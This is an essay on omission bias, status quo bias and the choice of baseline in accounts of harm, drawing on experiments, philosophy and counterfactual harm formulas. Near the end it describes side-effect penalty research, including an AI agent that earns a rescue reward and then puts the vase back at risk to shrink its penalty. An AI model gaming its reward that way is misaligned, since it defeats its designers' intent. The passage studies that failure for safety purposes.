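# Defaults, omission bias and status quo framing in moral choices

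## What defaults, omissions and the status quo are

A default is the outcome that takes effect if the person choosing does nothing. A new employee who ignores the pension forms may end up inside or outside the company scheme, depending on which default the employer set. Two tendencies can affect how people treat defaults. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by an omission as less bad than an equal or smaller harm caused by an act, or to prefer causing harm by omission. Status quo bias is a preference for the existing state beyond what its merits explain. Psychologists and economists began measuring these tendencies in the 1980s. Philosophers argue over whether they are mistakes, and governments and companies rely on defaults in areas such as pensions, organ donation and energy contracts.

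Omission bias and status quo bias usually favor the same option, because in most situations things stay as they are if nobody acts. A doctor who withholds a risky treatment, for example, avoids both acting and changing the patient's condition. This makes it easy to confuse the option that takes effect if nobody acts, the current state, and the option that people regard as normal or recommended.

### A dose that changes at midnight

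Suppose that at 11:30 p.m. a pump in a clinic is giving a patient 10 milligrams of a painkiller an hour. The day doctor programmed it to raise the dose to 20 milligrams at midnight. The night nurse can cancel the increase with one button or enter a different dose. The higher dose will ease the patient's pain, but it will also make him drowsy and slow his breathing. The clinic's written guideline for patients like him recommends 15 milligrams.

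The status quo is the current state of affairs, whether or not it will continue without action. In this example, it is the current dose of 10 milligrams. The default is 20 milligrams, the dose the patient will get if the nurse does nothing. The patient will get the recommended dose of 15 milligrams only if the nurse steps in.

To act is to intervene in what would otherwise happen, and to omit is to let it happen. The nurse omits if she stays in her chair and the patient's dose doubles, and she acts if she presses the button to keep the dose the same. A nurse who dislikes meddling would therefore stay in her chair tonight, while one who dislikes change would press the button. On most nights, both could be content to leave the pump alone.

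In their psychology review *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020) distinguish default bias, status quo bias and omission bias. Default bias concerns an explicit option that applies if the person takes no action. Status quo bias concerns an existing situation that a person can continue or change. Omission bias concerns acting or not acting when someone may come to harm. Feldman and colleagues link the three through normality, because people react more strongly to a bad outcome, for instance with more regret, when it follows from something unusual.

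Inaction is often the normal course, but not always. Feldman and colleagues cite work from 2002 by the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg and others, in which a prior loss led people to expect action. The usual pattern, in which action brings more regret than inaction, then weakened and even reversed. Something similar could happen on the ward. If another patient on the same schedule had stopped breathing the night before, everyone would expect the nurse to intervene, even though the pump's programme would be the same.

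### Reference points and loss aversion

A reference point is the state from which a person counts gains and losses. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In their survey *Anomalies*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) report that losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains for small or moderate sums of money.

Simple arithmetic shows how this produces attachment to whatever is in place. Suppose the extra pain relief at 20 milligrams and the extra alertness at 10 milligrams are each worth 5 to the patient, so the two doses are equally good. If 10 is the reference point, moving up gains 5 in relief and loses 5 in alertness, but the loss counts double, so the move comes to 5 − 10 = −5 and he would rather stay. If 20 is the reference point, moving down gains 5 in alertness and loses 5 in relief, which also comes to −5. He therefore prefers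 whichever dose is the reference point, though the doses themselves are the same in both cases. Tversky and Kahneman (1991) model such choices formally in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* and observe that a change of reference point often reverses a preference.

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1984) made the point earlier with a thought experiment about twins who have identical tastes and find two environments equally attractive. Circumstances then put one twin in each environment. Once each twin takes the new surroundings as a reference point, neither wants to swap. Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to imagine holding one of two jobs, which differed in salary and workplace temperature. Whichever job they started with, most people declined to switch.

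This explanation was already available when economists began to run experiments on the status quo. Kahneman and Tversky had proposed loss aversion in 1979 to explain choices between gambles. In 1980 the economist Richard Thaler used it to explain why people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, which he called the endowment effect. The 1984 article then applied loss aversion to the status quo. If people judge their options against the status quo, giving up its advantages counts as a loss, so they will lean towards keeping it. The idea was appealing because it relied on one assumption that had independent support, and because it applied even where switching takes no money or effort.

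Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to some of 77 students and asked them at what price they would sell. Other students, the choosers, got no mug and said at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with cash, but the median seller wanted $7.12 and the median chooser $3.12. Owners seem to want more because giving a thing up is painful, not simply because they come to like it more. In another study, 56 percent of students who had received a pen chose a pen over chocolate, compared with 24 percent of students who had not, but those who had received one did not rate pens as more attractive.

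Loss aversion predicts little until we specify the reference point. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, lists the status quo, past consumption, goals and recent expectations as candidates from the literature. For the patient on the ward, the status quo is 10 milligrams, and if the doctor told him about the increase, his expectation is 20. A goal taken from the guideline would be 15. A loss-averse nurse will be inclined to stop the pump if the reference point is the current dose, and to let it run if it is the expected dose.

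### Samuelson and Zeckhauser's evidence

The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser named status quo bias and ran the first controlled experiments on it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard an unpaid, in-class questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. Each main question had a neutral version, in which all the options were new, and several status quo versions, in which one option was already in place. Each student saw only one version of a question.

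In one question, a student inherits a large sum from a great-uncle and chooses between shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. In the status quo versions, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and students are told that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant. In the neutral version, 32 percent of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47 percent when the great-uncle already held them and 21 percent when he held something else. The groups were small (the 47 percent is nine students out of nineteen), but other questions gave similar results. In one, a road-safety commission had to split its budget between cars and highways. A 70–30 split in favour of cars was chosen by 52 percent when it was the current budget, 18 percent in the neutral version and 16 percent when the current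 budget was something else.

Across questions with two, three and four options, 46 of the 66 entries in their results followed the full pattern: most popular as the status quo, less so under neutral wording, least popular as the alternative. There were exceptions. When the choice was between a tan car and a white one, tan did worse as the status quo than under neutral wording. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summed up the pooled data in two equations. If N is the share that an option wins under neutral wording, then

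- its share as the status quo is 0.17 + 0.83N;
- its share as an alternative to the status quo is 0.83N.

These results may mean that about 17 percent of people choose whatever option is already in place, while the rest choose as they would have anyway. If so, two otherwise equally popular options would split roughly 59 to 41 in favour of the existing one. With four such options, the existing one would get about 38 percent and each of the others about 21 percent.

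These figures do not separate the status quo from the default. Samuelson and Zeckhauser define the status quo alternative as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision", which covers both. A student who leaves the great-uncle's portfolio alone keeps the existing state and also refrains from acting, and either could explain the choice. Their question about a water shortage comes closer to isolating the existing state. A new commissioner had to decide how much water a town would get, knowing what the previous commissioner had allotted in an earlier drought. The average choice was 153,000 acre-feet when the old figure was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. The commissioner had to choose an amount, so the old figure was more a reference point than a default. Later experimenters went further and used cases like the midnight dose, in which change happens unless somebody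 prevents it.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions. In 1986 some 9,185 Harvard employees belonged to one of eight health plans, and in a typical year only 3 or 4 percent of them switched. Since people may stay with a plan because they still like it, Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared long-standing members with new ones of similar age, who had no existing plan to keep. The incumbent plan, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, had covered 62 percent of members in 1980. In 1986, among people aged 52 to 61, it had 25 percent of new members and 50 percent of long-standing ones. Among those aged 21 to 31, the figures were 6 and 27 percent. Long-standing members would have had to switch at more than ten times the actual rate for their choices to come close to those of new members. Part of the gap may exist because long-standing members had doctors they wanted to keep. Many of them did switch when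 Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a cheaper version that kept the free choice of doctor.

The retirement data are weaker evidence of bias. Members of TIAA-CREF, a pension organisation for teachers and academics, divided their contributions between a fund of shares and a fund of bonds and similar assets, and they could change the split for future contributions every year at no cost. Only 28 percent of those surveyed had ever done so, and only one in three thought that their original split had been an informed choice. But new members chose much as old members did. Among people in their thirties, 49 percent of new members and 48 percent of old ones divided the money equally. The two groups differed most after the age of 50, when new members favoured bonds more. There is therefore little sign that most members would have chosen differently if they had started afresh.

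Samuelson and Zeckhauser offered several explanations for status quo bias besides loss aversion. Switching and rethinking a decision can both take time and effort, so some inertia is rational. People also anchor on a starting figure, justify their past choices to themselves and avoid steps they might regret. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concluded that the bias was "not solely prompted by" loss aversion, because it appeared in questions that did not mention gains or losses, such as those on the safety budget and the colour of a car. That argument is not decisive, because on Kahneman and Tversky's account the existing option can serve as the reference point without anyone mentioning losses. The alternatives in the status quo versions of the budget question also read as cuts to one programme and matching increases for the other.

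Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two online samples of just over 300 people each, after registering their plans. They found the bias in the budget, investment and job questions but little or none in the car colour question. They also estimated that the original study had on average only a 57 percent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They suggested that the colour question showed little bias because changing the colour of a car on order is easy and the buyer knows exactly what will arrive. A new job, by contrast, means moving house and meeting unknown colleagues, even if the question does not mention this. A respondent might likewise suppose that the commission had good grounds for its 70–30 split. Some apparent attachment to the status quo may therefore be a sensible guess about facts that the question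 does not give.

### The starting point in moral choices

In a choice between portfolios, the starting point affects which one looks more attractive. In a moral choice, it also affects whether a person seems to have harmed someone, failed to help them, or done neither. People draw these distinctions by comparison with some state of affairs, which philosophers call a baseline. Philosophers disagree about which baseline is the right one.

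Suppose the nurse cancels the increase and the patient spends the night in pain. If the baseline is the 20 milligrams he was due to receive, she took relief away from him, which looks like harming. If it is the 10 he was already getting, she left him no worse off and merely failed to help. Now suppose she lets the increase go ahead and he becomes dangerously drowsy. With a baseline of 10 milligrams, he got worse and she allowed it. With a baseline of 20, she seems to have done nothing to him. Changing the baseline doesn't change the drug, the patient or what happens to him. But most people think it worse to harm than to fail to help, so the choice of baseline can determine which option seems forbidden.

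Whoever describes the case can influence that choice. A handover note could truthfully read "stable on 10, increase at midnight?" or "due for 20 at midnight, withhold it?" Status quo framing is wording that presents one option as the existing or normal state and the other as a change. Kahneman and Tversky remarked that a physician could sway a patient's decision through framing, without distorting or suppressing any information.

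The nurse might also ask an AI adviser, an AI system that a person consults about what to do. If the adviser describes letting the pump run as "doing nothing", stopping the pump becomes the step that needs a justification. If it describes staying at 10 milligrams as "doing nothing", the increase needs the justification instead. Could that label change which dose seems morally required?

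## Which option counts as doing nothing: accounts of harm and their baselines

Stopping the pump does the same thing to the patient whichever handover note the nurse has read, so the note can matter only by changing what the nurse compares stopping with. Philosophers have proposed several baselines for defining harm. The choice between them matters because avoiding and relieving harm seems to count for more morally than providing benefits of similar or even greater size, as Shiffrin observes in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012).

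Harm here means overall harm. A surgeon who opens a man's chest to save his life harms him in one respect but benefits him on balance.

### The person's earlier state

The simplest baseline is how the person was before the act. A cat that scratches you harms you because you were better off a moment earlier, and you don't have to guess what might have happened otherwise. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* tests this idea with a case called Slow Decline. A patient has a disease that makes him feel steadily worse. His doctor treats him, and he keeps declining, but more slowly than he would have without treatment. He is worse off after the treatment than before it, so by this baseline the doctor harmed him. But the disease made him worse, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from the doctor's. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing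 treated patients with untreated ones.

A defender of the before-and-after comparison could count only the changes that the act itself causes. The decline would then not count, since the treatment does not cause it. Immerman answers with a case called Near Accident. A distracted driver is about to hit a pedestrian. You push her clear, and she falls and skins her knee. Your push made her worse off than she was a few seconds earlier, but it also saved her from the car. To see that you benefited her, we have to ask what would have happened without the push.

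In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh defends the earlier state as a baseline, arguing that its critics confuse suffering harm with being harmed by someone. The patient in Slow Decline suffers harm because he loses well-being, but it doesn't follow that the doctor harmed him. Elsewhere Unruh applies the distinction to a man called Cesar, whose pill makes him feel better for a short while. Cesar plausibly suffers harm when the effect wears off, but the pill did not harm him, because it caused only the improvement. The distinction preserves the earlier state as a measure of the harm a patient suffers, but it is less useful to the nurse, who wants to know whether she would be harming her patient. If his pain has been growing all evening, he may end the night worse off than he began it at either dose, and a simple before-and-after comparison would then imply that she harmed him whichever dose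 she gave.

### What would otherwise have happened

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off had it not happened. This is the most popular view of harm, and it deals easily with the cases above, because the patient would have declined faster without the treatment and the car would have hit the pedestrian without the push. It also explains how death can harm a person, since someone who dies in an accident may lose many good years.

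The hardest case for the counterfactual account of harm, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, comes from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Bobby Knight, furious at a perceived slight, chokes a philosopher called Phil. Without the techniques he learned in anger management classes, Knight would have dismembered Phil instead. Phil is therefore better off than he would have been without the choking, so the account implies that Knight did not harm him and even benefited him. Philosophers call this the preemption problem, because one bad event preempts a worse one. Ben Bradley, another critic of the account, objects that an attacker could make his attacks beneficial just by becoming the sort of lunatic who would otherwise do something worse.

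The same thing happens with good deeds. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman imagines cheering up a sad friend with kind words. Had he kept quiet, he would have invited her to dinner instead and cheered her up more, so the account implies that his kind words harmed her.

Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, shows that following the account can also lead to bad choices. You can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, and hitting the ring around it, which is too thin to aim at, wins $1,200. Hitting board 2 wins $100. Suppose that a dart that missed board 1 would have landed in the ring, while a dart that missed board 2 would have won nothing. On this account, hitting board 1 would then harm you and hitting board 2 would benefit you, although you have no reason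 to aim at board 2. The problem remains if the dart that missed board 1 only might have landed in the ring, because hitting board 1 then neither harms nor benefits you, while hitting board 2 still benefits you.

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, replies that the answer depends on how much control Knight has. If rage has overcome him, and choking Phil is the only way he can stop himself from doing worse, then the choking is good for Phil. If Knight acts freely, he could have left Phil alone, and we should compare the choking with a world in which he does not try to hurt Phil at all. Hanna classifies free acts by the agent's most basic intention, so choking and dismembering count as two ways of doing the same thing. Immerman objects with a deluded Knight who believes that clubbing people improves their characters. If this Knight had not been trying to hurt Phil, he would have clubbed him with a baseball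 bat to help him, which would have been worse for Phil than the choking. Hanna's comparison therefore implies that the choking did not harm Phil.

Neil Feit, who also defends the counterfactual account, supplements it with plural harm. A group of events harms someone if it is the smallest group such that, had none of them occurred, the person would have been better off. This handles cases with two independent threats, as when Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Neither event alone shortens his life much, but together they do. Plural harm helps less with Phil because, as Hanna points out, the choking by itself still counts as a benefit. Björn Petersson objects more generally that "making a difference to the worse for someone is essential to harming" (quoted in *Plural harm*). If so, the heart attack cannot become harmful merely by belonging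 to a group.

### The moral minimum

Immerman attributes the problem in the choking case to a baseline that is not neutral. Dismemberment is so bad that an attacker can do something less bad that is still terrible. In a neutral baseline, Knight would neither help nor harm Phil.

One way to get neutrality is to ask how the person would have fared if the agent had done the moral minimum, meeting every obligation and doing nothing more. Knight could have nodded at Phil or ignored him, and Phil would then have been better off, so the choking harms him. This baseline also fits neglect. Suppose an owner neglects his dog but would otherwise have beaten it. The counterfactual account counts the neglect as a benefit to the dog, but the moral minimum baseline counts it as a harm, because an owner who met his obligations would have fed and walked the dog.

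This baseline gives an implausible result in another case about a dog. A parent is out with a toddler when an angry dog runs at them, and the only way to stop it is to throw a rock, which injures the dog's shoulder. The parent had a duty to throw the rock, so the dog is no worse off than if the parent had done the moral minimum, and the baseline implies that the parent did not harm it. The parent did harm the dog, but had an excellent justification for doing so. The baseline also risks circularity, because anyone who hopes to explain our obligations partly by a duty not to harm cannot then define harm by our obligations.

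In the clinic, the obvious choice of moral minimum is the guideline dose of 15 milligrams. If the guideline sets the nurse's duty, following it cannot count as harming the patient, however badly he reacts. An AI adviser that treated official guidance as the neutral option would likewise miss any harm done by following it.

### Doing nothing to someone

Immerman prefers a baseline that makes no moral assumptions. On his worse than nothing account, an agent harms someone by leaving them any worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. Phil would have been better off if Knight had left him alone, and the dog would have been better off without the rock, so both are harmed, although only Knight does wrong. Immerman also notes that, in ordinary speech, a police officer who answers a complaint with "I didn't do anything to him" is denying that he harmed anyone, while one who says he was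 just doing what he was supposed to is offering an excuse.

On this account, a person who does nothing to someone can never harm them, so the neglectful owner does not harm his dog. Immerman accepts this but insists that neglect may still be very wrong. Someone who ignores the niece he is minding while she drowns has done something terrible, though drowning her himself would have been worse. So if an option counts as doing nothing, the objection that it harms someone does not apply, but other objections may.

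It is still unclear what counts as doing nothing. Almost everything we do affects other people a little (breathing in a shared room uses up some of their oxygen), so Immerman suggests that it might mean doing virtually nothing, or neither harming nor benefiting anyone, and does not choose between them. He does specify that the relevant period is the time during which the agent acted. That works well for a single shove but less well for the pump. If the nurse had programmed the midnight increase herself at 8 p.m., doing nothing at midnight could mean staying in her chair or never having touched the pump. Immerman faces a similar difficulty with a case in which Batman gives Robin a set of golf clubs and then takes them back. Batman's conduct as a whole leaves Robin no worse off than if Batman had done nothing, but taking back the clubs looks like a harm when considered alone.

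Johansson and Risberg (2025) identify a worse problem in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song, and he would have kicked Brian even if he had not sung. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the account implies that Alexander's singing harms Brian, which is absurd. If the kick were softer and the song lovelier, so that Brian ended up better off than if Alexander had done nothing to him, the account would imply that the kick does no harm.

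They also try to repair the account, without success. One repair compares the singing with a world in which Alexander neither sings nor does anything instead of singing. He might still kick Brian in that world, which would make it the right comparison. But suppose he only wants to show off his multitasking and would not kick Brian unless he was doing something else at the same time. Then he would not kick Brian if he did not sing, so the singing again counts as a harm. Another repair compares a world in which the agent does only the act in question with one in which she does nothing. This fails when Alexandria injects Brianne with two chemicals that together cause enormous pleasure, while either alone causes enormous pain. Each injection would then count as a harm, though Brianne is delighted with the result.

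The ordinary counterfactual account handles all of these cases because it removes one act and leaves the rest in place. Johansson and Risberg's objection applies only when someone does several things at once, but ward staff do that most of the time. A nurse who adjusts the pump while changing a dressing needs to know how each act affected the patient.

### The omission problem

Bradley's other objection to the counterfactual account is that it counts withholding a gift as harm. Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, which would have made Robin happy. The Joker asks Batman why he doesn't keep them for himself, and Batman does. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. If every withheld gift is a harm, the difference between harming and not helping, on which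 the nurse's choice depended, starts to disappear.

Some defenders answer that not giving is not an act, so the account does not apply to it. Immerman responds with a slightly different story, in which Batman hands the clubs to the Joker, which is certainly an act, and Robin would have got them if Batman had not done so. This seems no more harmful to Robin than the original version. Feit has made a similar criticism. On the worse than nothing account, neither version is a harm, since Robin ends up as he would have if Batman had done nothing to him.

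Justin Klocksiem looks instead at how likely the gift was. In his version, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. The change of mind suggests that Archie was never very likely to give the hat away, so Jughead would probably have no hat even if Archie had not changed his mind at that moment. Hanna thinks this is right if Archie is simply selfish. But suppose Archie keeps the hat because a fashion critic mocks it and he worries that Jughead won't like it. His generosity was then stable, and Jughead would have had the hat if the critic had not mocked it.

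Hanna therefore accepts that Batman's change of mind can harm Robin. The Joker harms Robin by preventing a benefit, just as a thief would harm a dying patient by stealing her medicine on its way to her. But the Joker prevents the benefit only by getting Batman to change his mind, so if the change of mind does not harm Robin, the Joker does not harm him either. Anyone who finds this conclusion excessive can note that the harm is very small, or amend the account so that losses below a certain size do not count. Hanna also suspects that we are quicker to call an act harmful when we think it wrong or malicious, which would explain why the Joker looks guiltier than Batman. Feit takes a similar line in *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017), accepting that failing to benefit someone can harm them, a conclusion others wanted to avoid.

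This does not make every omission a harm. Suppose Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Otherwise, he might simply never have thought of the idea, and Robin would be no better off. But if Batman had meant to give Robin a fortune, changing his mind would harm Robin greatly, and yet Hanna denies that Batman has an especially strong reason not to do so. He says the counterfactual account is about which events are harmful, not how much harms matter. This position is consistent, but it means that showing an option to be harmful no longer settles much about whether to choose it.

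### Doing without a fixed baseline

Norcross concluded from such cases that there is no single right comparison. An act can be worse for someone than one alternative and better than another, and the conversational context determines which alternative we have in mind. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) defends the standard view against him. Immerman objects that Knight seems to have harmed Phil even when the speaker has just mentioned the dismemberment, so context does not seem to have the effect Norcross claims. It is also not very informative to say that a gift of $100 is a harm compared with a gift of $200.

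In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme proposes a replacement for the baseline. Thieme's example is Arya, who has a painful disease and can take one of three drugs. The red one would cure her. One blue drug would relieve some symptoms but still leave her with a life not worth living. The other blue drug would do nothing, which is worse still. Arya likes blue, so she takes the partly effective drug, and would otherwise have taken the useless one. The counterfactual account therefore implies that she benefited herself. Thieme thinks we should ask whether the resulting life is close enough to the best available to be worth wanting, rather than compare the act with whatever would have replaced it.

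Thieme sorts the possible outcomes into two groups by whether the person's life in them is more like the best one available or the worst. An act benefits the person if it puts them in the better group and harms them if it puts them in the worse. Arya's two blue drugs both put her in the worse group, so taking either harms her. The method also handles preemption. In one case, Jill punches Jack, a rising film star, and ruins his career, but she would otherwise have shot him dead. She could also have left him alone, and his life after the punch is more like the one in which he is shot than the one in which he is left alone, so the punch harms him.

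This account has the advantage that no option has to count as doing nothing, but its verdicts depend on the whole range of options, including ones that nobody would take. Thieme describes a fund manager, Claire, who can hold her investments and do very well, buy into company X and lose a little, or buy into Y or Z and be ruined. She buys X. Since a small loss is more like success than ruin, Thieme concludes that buying X benefits her. If Y and Z were unavailable, X would be the worse of two options, and by the same method buying it would harm her. It is odd that adding two disastrous investments turns her loss into a benefit. Thieme also admits that "close enough" is vague.

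In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) suggest that the counterfactual account has trouble even with ordinary cases. In their first example, Ruth means to toss a coin at the next junction to decide which way to drive. One road probably leads to treasure and the other to a gang of kidnappers, but she dies before she gets there. There seems to be no answer to whether her death was bad for her, because she might equally well have gone either way. That is tolerable in a strange case, but if physical processes involve chance, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply, almost every case is a little like Ruth's. Suppose someone dies at 20. In most of the nearest possibilities in which he lives, he gains 2, 4 or 6 units of well-being, but in one a freak event in his brain leaves him in agony and he loses 10. The value of his death for him is then indeterminate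 between a loss of 6 and a gain of 10. Ignoring the freak possibilities would avoid this, but Peet and Pitcovski argue that it gives other strange results when the freak event is the one that actually happened.

Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) goes further, arguing that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without it nor true that he would not have been. If he is right, the choking case and the golf clubs are a distraction, because the counterfactual account already fails for the plain assaults and injuries it seemed to explain best. One natural response is to ask how probable each possibility was rather than what would have happened.

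### The default as an input

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, do this in a formula meant for machines that make decisions. They begin with the counterfactual comparative account but measure harm against a default action that somebody has to specify. For a drug this might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it might be standard practice. Write a for the action taken, ā for the default action, y for what happened, y* for what would have happened under the default, and U for how good an outcome is for the person affected. Leaving out background circumstances, the harm is

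h(a, y) = Σ P(y* under ā | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

Harm is a sum over every outcome the person might have had under the default. Each outcome better than the actual one adds the size of the difference multiplied by that outcome's probability, given what actually happened. Worse outcomes add zero, and a matching formula adds them up as benefit. Calculating these probabilities requires a causal model, a set of equations linking actions and chance factors to outcomes, because we cannot tell from data on how many patients recover which of them would have recovered anyway.

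Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Someone who simply maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that brings an equal extra benefit. To represent a more cautious attitude, Richens and colleagues define the harm-penalised utility

V = U − λh

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0 harm gets no extra weight. At λ = 1, an agent needs two units of extra benefit to accept one of extra harm, and in general it needs 1 + λ.

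They test this on clinical trial data for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default. The best dose is 19.3 milligrams a day without harm aversion and 17.3 milligrams at λ = 100. Choosing a somewhat lower dose than the one that maximises the average effect can remove 90 percent of the expected harm, measured against how patients would have fared without the drug, while giving up only 2 percent of the effect.

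Whether an omission counts as harm depends largely on the choice of default. Suppose Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is a friend with no obligation to him, the default is that he gets none, and she does him no harm. If she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and not doing so harms him. The cases differ only in what she owes him, so whoever sets the default has made the moral judgment before the formula is applied. This approach is close to the moral minimum baseline, and Immerman's dog example shows its danger. If the default is that a parent does their duty, and that duty is to throw the rock, then throwing it does the dog no harm.

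A fixed default does not solve preemption on its own either. If Alice robs Bob of his clubs a moment before Eve would have, Bob loses them under the default too. Richens and colleagues therefore count only Alice's direct effect on Bob. They hold Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so Eve does not rob Bob in the comparison.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes their outcome to fall below a certain level of well-being. This level need not match the result of anything the agent could have done, and people may disagree about it. Beckers and colleagues regard that as an advantage because it makes clear what a dispute is about. For example, two people may agree on all the facts about a doctor who euthanises a patient in great pain, but disagree about whether the doctor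 harmed him because they use different defaults. A family and a hospital could disagree in the same way after an automated system overlooks an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human reader of the scan would probably have achieved. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy overall, so it compares the death only with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

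They also describe an autonomous car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, injuring its driver, Bob. If the car had done nothing, the crash would have hurt him far more. Bob says he could have swerved round the vehicle unhurt if the car had alerted him. The car helped him compared with doing nothing but, if he is right about his driving, harmed him compared with alerting him.

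### Two treatments and three defaults

Richens and colleagues illustrate their formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. A doctor who looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Harm is then the probability that a patient dies who would have lived untreated. Treatment 1 never kills, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of the half who would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Subtracting λ times the expected harm from each treatment's expected utility gives 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so treatment 1 scores higher for any positive λ.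 Richens and colleagues note that doctors favour treatments like treatment 1.

The rest of the calculation is this report's own. It keeps the same patients, treatments and formula but changes the default. Suppose treatment 2 is the hospital's standard practice, so a patient gets it unless somebody intervenes. Harm is now the probability that a patient dies who would have lived on treatment 2. If the outcomes of the two treatments are independent, the expected harm of treatment 1 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The expected harm of treatment 2 is 0, because harm is measured against treatment 2 itself. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 − 0.16λ and treatment 2 scores 0.8, so treatment 2 now scores higher for any positive λ.

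| Default | Expected harm of no treatment | Expected harm of treatment 1 | Expected harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

The reversal does not depend on independence. Ten percent of all patients would live untreated or on treatment 1 but die on treatment 2. Since both treatments save 80 percent overall, at least another 10 percent must die on treatment 1 but live on treatment 2. The expected harm of treatment 1 is therefore at least 0.1 when treatment 2 is the default.

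The choice of default can also outweigh a real difference in survival. Suppose an improved treatment 1 cures 75 percent of patients and still harms nobody. Half of the remaining quarter recover anyway, so 87.5 percent survive, or 75 more in every thousand than on treatment 2. With no treatment as the default, the improved drug is preferred at any nonnegative λ. With treatment 2 as the default, the improved drug's expected harm is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, and treatment 2 is preferred once λ exceeds 0.75. That is a low level of harm aversion by medical standards, since Richens and colleagues use values of 10 and 100 for aripiprazole.

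Hospitals have standard treatments, and Richens and colleagues themselves suggest standard practice as the natural comparison for a negligent doctor, so treatment 2 could be a default even though it kills people. The formula is the same whichever default is used, and it does not determine which one is right.

### Baselines for AI agents that should avoid side effects

An AI agent rewarded only for completing a task has no incentive to avoid breaking things along the way. Designers can add a penalty for changing the surroundings, but they must then choose a baseline for measuring change. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind examined several baselines and found that some create bad incentives.

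The starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began. As in Slow Decline, its weakness is that it penalizes the agent for changes the agent did not cause. If a person is about to eat a piece of sushi from a conveyor belt, which would change the world irreversibly, the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the sushi away.

The inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, the agent no longer has a reason to interfere with the person's meal. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt that is carrying it towards the edge. Without the agent the vase would have smashed, so the intact vase counts as a side effect and is penalised. Once the agent has collected its reward for the rescue, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

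The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing from the current state of the world. Once an agent has rescued a vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back in danger would incur a penalty. But this baseline can miss delayed harm from the agent's earlier actions. Suppose the agent opens a door on its way out, and an hour later the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. Doing nothing at that moment would also have let the vase fall, so the agent incurs no penalty for the breakage. Designers can partly fix this by projecting an action's later effects when the agent takes it. Even so, once the agent has opened the door, the open door is part of its starting state, so it has no incentive to go back and close it.

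Suppose such an agent ran the pump and cancelled the midnight increase. Compared with the starting state, nothing has changed, because the patient is still on 10 milligrams. Compared with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, he would have been on 20, so the agent has an incentive to raise the dose. Under a stepwise baseline, doing nothing at one in the morning means leaving him on 10, because the agent has already chosen that dose.

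## Arguments over whether favouring inaction or the existing state is a mistake

The baseline matters because people give extra weight to harm measured from it. In the formula of Richens and colleagues, λ sets this extra weight, and when λ is zero the default has no effect on how two treatments rank. So if the extra weight is a mistake, a nurse choosing between two doses can ignore the baseline and compare what each would do to her patient.

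### Goals that omission bias defeats

The psychologists Baron and Ritov (1994) argue in *Reference points and omission bias* that leniency towards omissions is a bias "because it prevents us from achieving our goals", meaning goals about outcomes. Suppose a child has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu, and a vaccine would remove that risk but kill 6 in every 10,000 children. Many people in an earlier study of theirs would have refused such a vaccine. If a parent's goal is to keep the child alive, refusing works against it, because it makes the child 4 in 10,000 more likely to die.

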